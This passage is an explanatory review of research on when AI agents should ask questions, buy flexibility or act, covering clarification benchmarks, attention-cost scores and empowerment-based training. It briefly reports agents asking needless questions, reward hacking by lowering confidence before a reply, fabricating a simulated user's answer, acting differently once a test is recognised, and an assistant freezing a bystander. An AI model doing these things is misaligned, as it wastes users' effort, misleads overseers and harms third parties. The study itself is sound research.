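Shayegani and colleagues describe two habits in the agents' reasoning. *Execution-first bias* means concentrating on how to do a task instead of whether to do it. *Request-primacy* means treating the user's request as enough to justify an action. Long tasks encourage both, because the agent always has another action it can take.

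One agent could easily have both faults, asking about a gap it can see that doesn't matter and overlooking one that does.

### Asking about the right facts

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the missing facts that would change the best plan. In its 43 planning tasks, an operator knows facts missing from the records. In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. The operator knows that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which doesn't. The researchers call the fact about vehicle 2 a *twin* because it sounds as important as the fact about vehicle 1 but makes no difference to the plan.

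Software calculates how much each hidden fact matters. If ℓ is the loss from using plan x, the value of knowing a fact is

Δ = min over x of max{ℓ(x; fact false), ℓ(x; fact true)}

This is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent never learns whether the fact holds. Δ is zero when the same plan is best either way. In a task about blending sweets, for example, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the agent has no reason to ask about the price.

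Three of the four models asked questions regularly. They learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins, so they only slightly favoured the useful facts. This preference disappeared on the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered.

First plans were unworkable in 5 to 28 percent of tasks when the models had every fact, and in 58 to 98 percent when they had to ask for information. The models recovered after the operator rejected a plan, including GLM-5.3 Flash, which had asked almost nothing. The final plan partly measures how well an agent learns from rejection, so Tang and colleagues score the first plan separately.

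### Preferences that appear along the way

Users don't always have complete preferences for the agent to discover. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks with four kinds of preference. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models, on a scale where 1 means the agent fully satisfied the preference.

| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
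| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm but unstated | Needs a particular shoe size | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | Would like non-GMO but can live without it | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, with a fallback | Wants strawberry but will settle for vanilla | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered by what the agent shows | Wants checked luggage after seeing a fare that includes it | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Every model satisfied all of a user's preferences in fewer than 30 percent of cases. An agent can't discover a triggered preference by asking what the user wants, because the user doesn't know yet. It has to show them options, which is another reason to offer a short menu before committing.

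The very low shopping score may exaggerate the problem. In one task, the simulated shopper wants a tub of protein powder with 19 servings but will say so only if the agent mentions that size. Real shoppers seldom have such a specific preference.

The researchers also required the agents to state, before each step, whether they were still uncertain about the user's preferences. This made little difference to the stronger of the five models, all of which are now old, and caused some of the others to ask too often. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed every travel task without this requirement and only 57 percent with it.

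### Putting a price on attention

Once a test includes useful and useless questions, it needs a way to weigh a better result against the user's effort. Zhang and colleagues charge the agent for each question q and add up the charges:

A = Σ [1 + e(q) + w(q)]

Here e(q) measures how hard the question is to read and answer, and w(q) measures how avoidable it was. Both run from 0 to 1, so each question incurs a penalty of 1 to 3 units. An agent can avoid asking a customer to confirm their only order, but it has to ask whether they would accept a particular replacement, since only they can approve it.

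The agent's overall score is

U = R − λA

where R is its reward for the task, from 0 to 1, and λ is the amount of reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. Suppose one agent earns 0.50 with questions that cost 4 units, and another earns 0.46 with questions that cost 1. At λ = 0.03, their scores are 0.38 and 0.43, so the agent that asks less does better. They tie when λ is about 0.013.

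A language model rates the questions, so Zhang and colleagues checked the resulting burden score against human judgement. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations, with the same number of questions in both conversations of a pair. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher burden score more tiring 75 percent of the time.

The researchers then limited the number of questions that eight models could ask in customer service tasks.

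| Limit | Reduction in attention cost | Reward lost, in points out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

With these limits, the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their total reward. These figures look better than those in the last column because agents earn much of their reward without asking questions.

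Nobody knows the right λ for every user, so Zhang and colleagues also report the λ above which a user is better off with a limit. It is about 0.02, which means giving up two points of reward to avoid one unit of cost.

They also tried a filter that only allowed questions whose estimated information gain exceeded a threshold. It didn't reduce the attention cost, and reward fell by 2 points. The reason may be the same as in the example of the hotel guest's favourite floor, where the more informative question was less valuable.

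The attention cost doesn't penalise an agent for questions it should have asked but didn't. In a shopping test, agents with no limit learned only 31 percent of the requirements the simulated shoppers held back. Missing questions lower the reward, but a tester who looks only at the quality of the questions asked would overlook them.

Ta and colleagues score agents by regret. They subtract the agent's reward from the reward a strong reference strategy would earn on the same task, then divide by the reference strategy's advantage over answering at once. A score of 0 matches the reference strategy, and a score of 1 matches answering at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56, GPT-4.1 scored 0.58, and K2-Think V2 scored 8.75. In a product search test, three models scored between 0.99 and 2.01, so asking questions earned them about the same reward as answering at once, or less.

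The penalty in this benchmark depends on how much text the assistant writes, which is only a rough guide to the user's effort. The reference strategy is also imperfect, so a score of 0 isn't necessarily the best possible.

### What agents do in everyday use

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy includes records of how often its programming agent, Claude Code, stops to consult the user. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reasons for stopping were:

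| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The agent stops to ask more often on more complex tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it needs help. Anthropic cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. We can't tell from the records whether it does, because they don't show what would have happened if the agent had carried on.

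The users' interruptions are a clue to when the agent should have asked. In 32 percent of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, some of which the agent could presumably have asked for. But an interruption doesn't always mean the agent failed. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5 percent of turns and more experienced users in about 9 percent, yet the experienced users also approved actions automatically more often. They seem to let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. For a user who watches that closely, a reversible guess can be better than a question.

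### What agents pay for flexibility

No published benchmark seems to both vary the price of flexibility and state how likely the user is to need it. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It had models make 240 choices between pairs of hotel rooms that differed in price, view, refundability and several other features. It then used those choices to estimate how much extra each model would pay for a refundable booking, and compared this with an estimate from a 2015 study of hotel guests.

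A refund is worth more to someone who is likely to cancel. A non-refundable room costs P whether or not the traveller goes, and a refundable one costs P + F only if they go. The two cost the same on average when the chance of cancelling is F/(P + F). The last column applies this formula to a room with a non-refundable price of HK$2,400, the middle of the range.

| Who chose | Extra paid for a refundable room | Chance of cancelling that would justify it |
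| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel guests | HK$122 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HK$439 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | HK$712 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HK$1,616 | 40% |

Few travellers cancel 40 percent of their trips, so Llama 3.3 70B would buy too much flexibility for most of them. But the prompts didn't include the probability of cancelling, so we can't tell from these choices whether a model would pay less for flexibility when that probability is lower.

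Facts about the user had a large effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices. When the user was a student on a tight budget, the model always picked the cheapest room, whatever the refund terms. When the user's company was paying, the model's choices implied that a refund was worth HK$11,609, although no room cost more than HK$3,200.

### A test with flexibility for sale

The ticket example can be turned into a test of all three moves, though this design is only an illustration and nobody has run it. In the base case, Thursday has a 0.8 chance of being the right day, the changeable ticket costs $40 more than the fixed one, a question costs $50, and the right day is certain to become clear in time. The fixed ticket is then worth $40, the changeable ticket $60, and asking $50.

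The tester varies one quantity at a time and leaves the others at their base values. As before, the fixed ticket is worth 300p − 200 and asking is worth 100 − c, where p is the chance of Thursday and c the cost of a question. With a premium of m and a chance q of learning the day in time, the changeable ticket is worth

300(p + (1 − p)q) − 200 − m

A good agent should switch moves once as each quantity rises.

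| What varies | Best move at low values | Where it should switch | Best move at high values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of Thursday, from 0.5 to 1 | Changeable ticket | 0.87 | Fixed ticket |
| Premium, from $0 to $100 | Changeable ticket | $50 | Ask |
| Cost of a question, from $0 to $100 | Ask | $40 | Changeable ticket |
| Chance of learning the day in time, from 0 to 1 | Ask | 0.83 | Changeable ticket |

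The tester repeats each case and finds the point where the agent chooses each move half the time. That point shows what kind of mistake the agent makes. An agent that keeps asking until a question costs $70 undervalues the principal's time. One that buys the changeable ticket at any premium ignores its price.

Regret measures how much each mistake loses. If a question costs $55, asking is worth $45 and the changeable ticket is worth $60, so an agent that asks has a regret of $15. An agent that switches from asking to the changeable ticket when a question costs $42, instead of $40, loses at most $2 on any decision. A test that only counted right answers would treat that error the same as the $15 one.

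The next table gives the scores of four simple agents on 16 cases. Across these cases, the chance of Thursday is 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 or 0.95. The premium is $20, $60, $80 or $100, and a question costs $10, $30, $70 or $90. The chance of learning the day in time is 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

| Agent | Best move chosen | Average regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always buys the fixed ticket | 2 of 16 | $22.50 |
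| Always buys the changeable ticket | 5 of 16 | $17.19 |
| Always asks | 9 of 16 | $11.56 |
| Asks if it is less than 90% confident, otherwise buys the fixed ticket | 11 of 16 | $8.13 |

The agent with the confidence threshold does best, but it ignores the premium and the cost of a question. More than half of its total regret comes from the two cases where a question costs $70 or $90. The test overrates the agent that always asks, because asking is the best move in nine cases. A real version should make each move best in about the same number of cases, for the same reason that Li and colleagues use matched pairs.

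The test should also separate poor decisions from poor estimates. In one version, the prompt states that the chance the principal wants to travel on Thursday is 0.8. In another, the agent sees the principal's last ten trips, eight of them on a Thursday. If the agent's regret is low in the first version and high in the second, it can weigh the moves but is bad at judging what the principal wants.

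### Getting the details right

The scoring also needs to be checked. *FinalityBench* (2026), which tests agents on payments that may still fail or change, measures how many more dollars an agent loses than a reference plan. Its researchers tried 1,215 plans on each of 40 tasks and found one better than the reference on eight tasks. Six of those eight cases exposed real defects in the reference. The ticket test has few moves, but the best choice can be a combination of them, as it was for the principal who answered from memory.

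The order of the options can bias the results. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose among New York hotels and showed every choice in two orders. Five of the models chose the first hotel listed at least 88 percent of the time, so their choices were almost no evidence of what they valued.

The results also depend on the wording and on whether the model reasons before answering. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the description of a hotel's club, the amount Llama 3.3 70B would pay for access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. In Kireyev's tests, a small model valued one extra review point at $1,020 when it answered directly and at $147 when it reasoned first. A tester should describe each ticket at similar length and report how much the switching points change with the format.

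Simulated principals are a more serious weakness, because they tend to be too helpful. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43 percent of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary language model in the same role. The researchers then adjusted the simulated operator to match the human replies, which raised its rate to 48 percent.

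A test's result can reverse depending on how forthcoming the user is. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that checks each question against a record of what the user has already said. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, this check raised reward by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the agent asked for. It lowered reward by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions. In the ticket test, a principal who always answers immediately and correctly makes asking look better than it is, so the tester should base the rates of delay and error on data from real people.

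The costs are invented too. In the base case, buying the changeable ticket is right if a question costs $50 but wrong if it costs $30. The tester can instead report regret over a range of costs, as Zhang and colleagues do with their break-even λ. A company can then use the cost that fits its own staff.

An agent may also recognise that it is taking a test, because few real bookings come with round prices, an exact probability and a dollar value for the manager's attention. It may then calculate carefully during the test but guess when it books a real trip. The tester can make the cases more natural by putting the fares on a simulated airline page and replacing the dollar value with a calendar full of meetings. But then the best move is less certain, because nobody can put an exact dollar value on interrupting a meeting. A sensible compromise is to run both versions and check whether the agent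 still asks less when the calendar is full.

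## How can an agent be trained to choose well?

Once developers can score an agent's choices, they can use the scores to train it. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so an agent will learn to ask useful questions only if the score reflects the value of the answers. The usual way of scoring chat models doesn't account for that value.

### Why ratings can favour guessing

Developers commonly show raters a conversation with several possible next replies, and train the model towards the replies the raters prefer. A rater sees that a clarifying question contains no answer, but doesn't see the better answer that would come after the user replied.

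Suppose 100 raters ask who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, with 70 thinking of the 1947 film and 30 of the remake. The reply "Edmund Gwenn" immediately gives 70 of them the right answer, while asking which film they mean gives nobody an answer yet. If the raters judge only the first reply, most will prefer the guess. If they judged the finished conversation, asking would satisfy all 100, because each would end up with the right answer.

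Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so often assume one meaning, but their evidence is indirect. They used a scoring model trained on 3.8 million ratings of single replies to choose among clarifying questions for training. This improved the final answers for one of three language models and made little difference to the other two. Ratings of single replies therefore seem to be a poor guide to which question is useful, but the experiment didn't test whether guesses get higher ratings than questions.

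### Judging a reply by what follows

To address this, Zhang, Knox and Choi scored each reply by how the conversation turned out. They took questions with several accepted answers and simulated a different user wanting each one. When the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied and the model then answered. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. They scored a direct answer the same way, without the extra exchange, and preferred it in a tie.

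The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The answer score measures agreement with the accepted answers, from 0 to 100.

| How the model was trained | How often it asked | Answer score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To answer at once | 0% | 24.8 |
| To imitate example questions | 100% | 31.5 |
| The same, then with ratings of single replies | 100% | 30.9 |
| The same, then with scores from later turns | 100% | 36.5 |
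| To choose between asking and answering, with scores from later turns | 57% | 29.1 |

Training on later turns taught the model to ask better questions, but did less to teach it when to ask. In a test with Llama 2, the model's decisions about whether to ask agreed with human judgements of ambiguity 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random decisions. The scoring also barely penalized asking, which counted as the better choice if it satisfied even one more user.

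*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to everyday requests, such as asking for a pasta recipe. One language model played users with different tastes, and GPT-4, which was given those tastes, wrote an ideal answer for each user. The model being trained held ten conversations for each pairing of request and user. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most likely and trained the model on it. After two rounds, the model's answers beat those of the original model on 72 percent of tasks.

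Training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering, so the researchers also trained it on answers it had written after the best conversations. Because each conversation ended after a random number of exchanges, up to three, the model could learn what to ask but not when to stop asking.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, added a charge for the user's effort. To score a reply, they simulated several ways the conversation might continue and averaged

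task success − min(λ × amount of text, 1) + interactivity

The middle term penalizes longer text, up to a maximum of 1, and λ sets how fast the penalty grows. A language model scored interactivity from 0 to 1. When 201 people wrote documents with AI help, the trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 percent. The interactivity term is a weakness, though, because a judge may reward an engaging question even if the answer would change nothing.

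A newer approach hides known facts from the agent so that developers can measure which ones its questions recover. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed up to 15 details from descriptions of photographs. A small model, Qwen3 8B, questioned a simulated user and then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered.

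With one question per missing detail, training raised this share from 28 to 78 percent. Without questions, the original model recovered 15 percent and the trained one 14 percent, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

Then 76 people used both models to recreate photographs and stopped answering questions whenever they chose. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their pictures also came closer to the originals. But each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so people did more work per question.

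The model again didn't learn when to stop, because the number of questions was fixed during training. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when it asked one per missing detail. Training it with simulated users who lost patience didn't give it a clear advantage with impatient users.

### Rewarding useful questions

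*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method meant to teach an agent what to ask and when. In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The agent can answer at once or ask up to three questions first. CIGAsk trains the agent with a reward that has three parts.

The first is the *outcome reward*, which measures how closely the final answer matches the right one. The second is a reward for each question, based on how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the right answer:

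gain = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.3 before the user replies. If the agent asks which year the user means and hears "2019", the probability rises to 0.9, so the gain in log probability is log 3, or about 1.1. If the agent asks for "more context", the user may just repeat the request, which leaves the probability at 0.3 and the gain at zero. The agent receives a reward of 0.3 times the gain, with limits on very large and very small values.

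A fixed reference model calculates these probabilities. If the agent's current version calculated them, the reward for the same question would change as the agent changed. The agent might also earn more reward by becoming less sure of the right answer before the reply. When the researchers let the current version calculate the probabilities, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the agent asked about only 23 percent of ambiguous requests instead of 87 percent.

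The third part depends on whether people have labelled the request as ambiguous:

| Request | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If a request is ambiguous with probability *a*, asking earns an average reward of 0.6*a* − 0.3 and not asking earns −0.3*a*. This part of the reward therefore favours asking whenever *a* is above one third. Like a confidence threshold, it doesn't take the stakes into account.

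The next table shows what each part contributed on a test about financial tables, using Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples of clarification only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Outcome reward | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Outcome reward and gain | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Outcome reward and ambiguity labels | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

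The agent learned when to ask mostly from the labels, and the gain made its questions more useful. But it still asked too often. Only about 16 percent of requests in the dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates, roughly six in ten of the requests it asked about were already clear. A version based on another model, Gemma 2 9B, asked far fewer unnecessary questions. It asked about 81 percent of ambiguous requests and 3 percent of clear ones, and its answer score was 0.774.

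CIGAsk also depends on the *user simulator*, the language model that plays the user in training, because an agent can't learn that a question is good if the simulated user answers it wrongly. The main results used GPT-4o. Replacing it with Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed the answer score, but replacing it with Qwen2.5 3B lowered the score to 0.677. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the 7B simulator's reply fitted the user's real meaning in all eight, but the 3B simulator's reply did in only one.

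All these simulators were cooperative, whereas real people often leave out the fact that would correct a mistake. More realistic simulators may help. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a simulator when a judge finds its replies hard to tell from a real user's. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes simulators that learn from real conversations and are then trained further to behave realistically. REVOIR, from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, avoids training the agent but still relies on a model to predict what users would say.

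### Helping without knowing the goal

The methods so far reward an agent for finding one right answer. An agent can also learn to help a person reach whatever they turn out to want, without working out what that is.

*Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Formally, it is

max I(A; S)

where A is the person's sequence of actions and S is the situation afterwards. I is their *mutual information*, the amount that knowing the actions would reveal about the situation, and the maximum is over the ways the person could choose their actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the person can bring about.

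*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors for a person. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. If the robot opens B and C, the person can choose between two places, which is one bit of empowerment. Opening A and D as well adds no empowerment.

They tested the idea on a simulated person whose way was blocked by heavy objects. The agent could move the objects but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. The table gives the results when the person started in the centre of the grid, with steps counted only for successful attempts.

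| What the agent did | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from all the spaces in the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the goal was the best method when the agent had a short, correct list of candidates. Otherwise, an agent using this method sometimes put an object on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the agent no further evidence, so neither made progress. The agent that increased empowerment avoided this but took longer.

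In a second test, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so the researchers used a rough substitute, rewarding the copilot for putting the craft where random controls would lead to widely varying positions. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot and 17 percent with one trained without the extra reward.

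### Stopping where the person must decide

In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues made empowerment easier to learn by measuring the influence of people's actual actions instead of the greatest influence they could have. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues used this idea to train a coding assistant called Empower, which writes the predictable part of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice.

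The training needs only finished programs. The researchers cut each program at a random point and had a language model estimate how likely the original continuation was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest piece of that continuation for which

−log₂ P(piece, given the program so far) < η

This means the whole piece must have a probability above 2 to the power of −η, where η is a threshold the developer sets. Suppose a programmer has typed "for price in". The original program might continue like this:

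| Next part | Probability of this part | Probability of everything so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| prices | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| : | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| New line | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| if | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| price > | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

When η is 0.32, the probability has to stay above 0.80. The assistant learns to stop after the new line, so the programmer decides what to do with each price. When η is 4, the probability only has to stay above about 0.06, and the assistant also writes "if price >" but leaves the number to the programmer.

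Predictability is connected to empowerment because predictable text reveals little about where the program is going, so a programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it. But text that is hard to predict isn't always important. A variable's name may be hard to predict and still make no difference to the program, so Empower can leave trivial choices to the programmer too.

Eighteen people tried Empower and an untrained assistant whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) each. Fourteen said they would rather use Empower.

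| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Empower made 38 percent fewer suggestions than the other assistant, and people accepted a larger share of them. But people still rejected more than nine in ten of Empower's suggestions, and by these averages they accepted about 17 from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. The study can't separate how much of the preference for Empower came from stopping at the right place and how much from shorter suggestions.

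Tests with simulated programmers provide better evidence on that point, because they compared Empower with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. On hard problems, the programmers' success rate was on average 192 percent higher with Empower than with one of these assistants, or nearly three times as high. The same language model wrote the training programs and played the programmer in the main test, which may have made the programmer's next steps unusually easy to predict. But Empower also did better when a different model played the programmer.

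Empower's threshold is based on confidence and doesn't account for the stakes. This matters little in a code editor, where the programmer can reject a suggestion with one key. But an agent that books travel can't safely treat a purchase as routine just because the principal usually makes it.

### Penalties for closing off the future

Computer scientists have also tried to stop agents from destroying options as a side effect of their work. For example, a robot rewarded only for speed has no reason to go around a vase if knocking it over is faster. Three methods change the reward, usually by comparing the effects of the robot's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

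| Method | What it measures | Effect on the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative reachability | Which situations can still be reached | Penalises making them harder to reach |
| Attainable utility preservation | How well the agent could pursue a set of other goals | Penalises changes in either direction |
| Future tasks | Whether the agent could complete tasks it may receive later | Rewards keeping them possible |

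All three would discourage breaking the vase. Relative reachability penalises the loss of every situation in which the vase is whole. Attainable utility preservation penalises breaking the vase if one of the other goals needs it. It also discourages the agent from gaining abilities it doesn't need, such as control of every door in the building. The future-tasks method comes closest to option value, because it is based on what the agent may have to do next.

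These methods are most useful when the agent can't list what the principal might want. If it can, a fixed penalty for giving up options may make it keep too many open. Suppose the assistant is 95 percent sure of Thursday and can choose between the fixed ticket, worth $85, and the changeable one, worth $60. A $60 penalty for giving up Friday would reduce the fixed ticket's score to $25, so the assistant would buy the changeable ticket, even though it is worth $25 less. The $85 already includes the chance that Friday is the right day, so subtracting the penalty counts that risk twice.

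It also matters who can use the options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out that a situation may remain possible even though a particular person can no longer bring it about. Suppose an assistant locks a manager's calendar so that only the assistant can change it. Every schedule is still possible, so a measure of reachability may show no loss. But the manager's empowerment has fallen, because her own actions no longer change the schedule.

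### What can go wrong with preserving choice

Empowerment measures how many options people have, regardless of whether they want them. Suppose an assistant can let a manager pick one of eight nearly identical rooms at the quiet Garden hotel, or hold one room there and one at Central, near the station. The eight rooms give her three bits of choice, and the two hotels give her only one. But in the earlier example, choosing between the hotels was worth $96 to her, compared with $68 for the Garden alone. People may also never use the options they have, as unused gift cards show.

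An agent that values keeping options open may avoid finishing anything. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and kept the spacecraft hovering, because a craft in the air can still go in many directions. An assistant with the same reward might keep renewing a hotel hold and never confirm the room. Du and colleagues combined empowerment with a reward for landing and adjusted the weights to address this, but the best weight may differ between tasks.

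Preserving choice can also push work onto the person. Du and colleagues compare a robot that clears a blocked hallway with one that carries the person through it. Someone who wants to walk may prefer the first, but someone who hired an assistant to get a job done may not want the hardest parts back. Ellis and colleagues allow for this in one of their scores. A correct program earns

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

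A correct program scores about 0.86 if the programmer reads 500 tokens and writes 200, but about 0.73 if the assistant's suggestions are so short that the programmer reads 100 and writes 600. The weights are guesses, but a score like this takes the person's effort into account.

Finally, an agent can give one person more choices and leave another with fewer. Yang and colleagues built small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer and serve the user's goal. They checked whether each left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random did. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts.

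| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: empowering assistant | Bystander lost empowerment: goal-inferring assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred the user's goal did more harm when it had more power, so the problem isn't limited to empowerment. The harm probably increased because the assistant froze a bystander who got in the way. Some of the harm came from doing nothing, as when a bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant learned to leave the box in place because moving it didn't help the user. An assistant that moves boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so a loss by this measure doesn't always mean the assistant left the bystander worse off than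 before.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the user's and bystander's combined empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts where serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Office assistants face the same conflict, because reserving three meeting rooms to keep a manager's options open leaves her colleagues with fewer options.

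### A proposal: training on regret

None of these methods trains an agent on tasks where it can commit, pay for flexibility or defer, and where each option has a price. The ticket test could provide such training. The scheme below is a proposal that nobody appears to have tried.

The developer would generate many tasks that vary in their stakes, their probabilities, and the drawbacks of keeping options open and of asking. Each task would have a simulated principal with a hidden preference. Some principals could state what they want, while others could only recognise it when they saw it, so that handing the decision back would sometimes be better than asking a question. The agent would receive a higher reward for lower regret.

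The table gives the regret for each move in three tasks, using the original ticket prices and assuming that the right day becomes clear in time.

| Task | Buy the fixed ticket | Buy the changeable ticket | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% chance of Thursday, a question costs $50 | $20 | $0 | $10 |
| 80% chance of Thursday, a question costs $20 | $40 | $20 | $0 |
| 95% chance of Thursday, a question costs $50 | $0 | $25 | $35 |

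An agent that always responds the same way would do badly on at least one of these. The scores also show how serious each mistake is, unlike a label of "ambiguous" or "clear".

Rewards should depend on expected values, not on how a particular trip turns out. With a 90 percent chance of Thursday, the fixed ticket gains $100 nine times in ten and loses $200 the other time. On average it is worth $10 more than the changeable ticket, but results vary so much from trip to trip that the developer would need around 300 trips to show reliably which ticket was better, compared with just one if the rewards used expected values.

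An agent could receive a separate reward for asking questions, as in CIGAsk, but that reward should measure how much the answer improves the decision. In the earlier hotel example, a reward for raising the probability the agent assigns to the guest's exact preference would favour the question about floors over the far more valuable one about an accessible room.

As in the ticket test, some tasks should include the numbers and others should require the agent to estimate them. Otherwise the agent may learn to do the arithmetic only when it is given numbers. The training should also include ordinary tasks, so that the agent doesn't forget how to finish a job after learning to ask about it.

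The agent might learn to exploit the simulated principal. If the principal answers everything, the agent can ask one enormous question and get all the details at once. M R and colleagues told their simulator to answer only what the agent asked, but training still made the agent's questions longer, and nothing in the reward discouraged length. CIGAsk's simulator was told to push back against vague questions. In some failed attempts, the agent wrote a question and then made up the user's answer. A developer should penalize the length of both questions and answers, accept answers only from the principal, and test the agent first with a simulator not used in training and then with real people.

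The agent may also settle on one move. Before its reward training began, the CIGAsk model never asked a question in tests, even though it had learned from examples of clarification. Rewards can't reinforce a move that the agent never tries, so early training should make it try all of them. As in the ticket test, each move should be best in about the same number of tasks. The developer should also report regret separately for the tasks where each move is best, because an overall average can hide the agent's overuse of one move.

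The prices used in training may be wrong. If the developer sets the cost of a question at $1 when an interruption costs people $20, the agent will interrupt them too often and still have almost no regret in training. The agent will also treat hotel holds and meeting rooms as free unless the score includes what they cost other people. The developer can look for such errors by letting real users choose how often the agent may interrupt them, then comparing their choices with the prices used in training.
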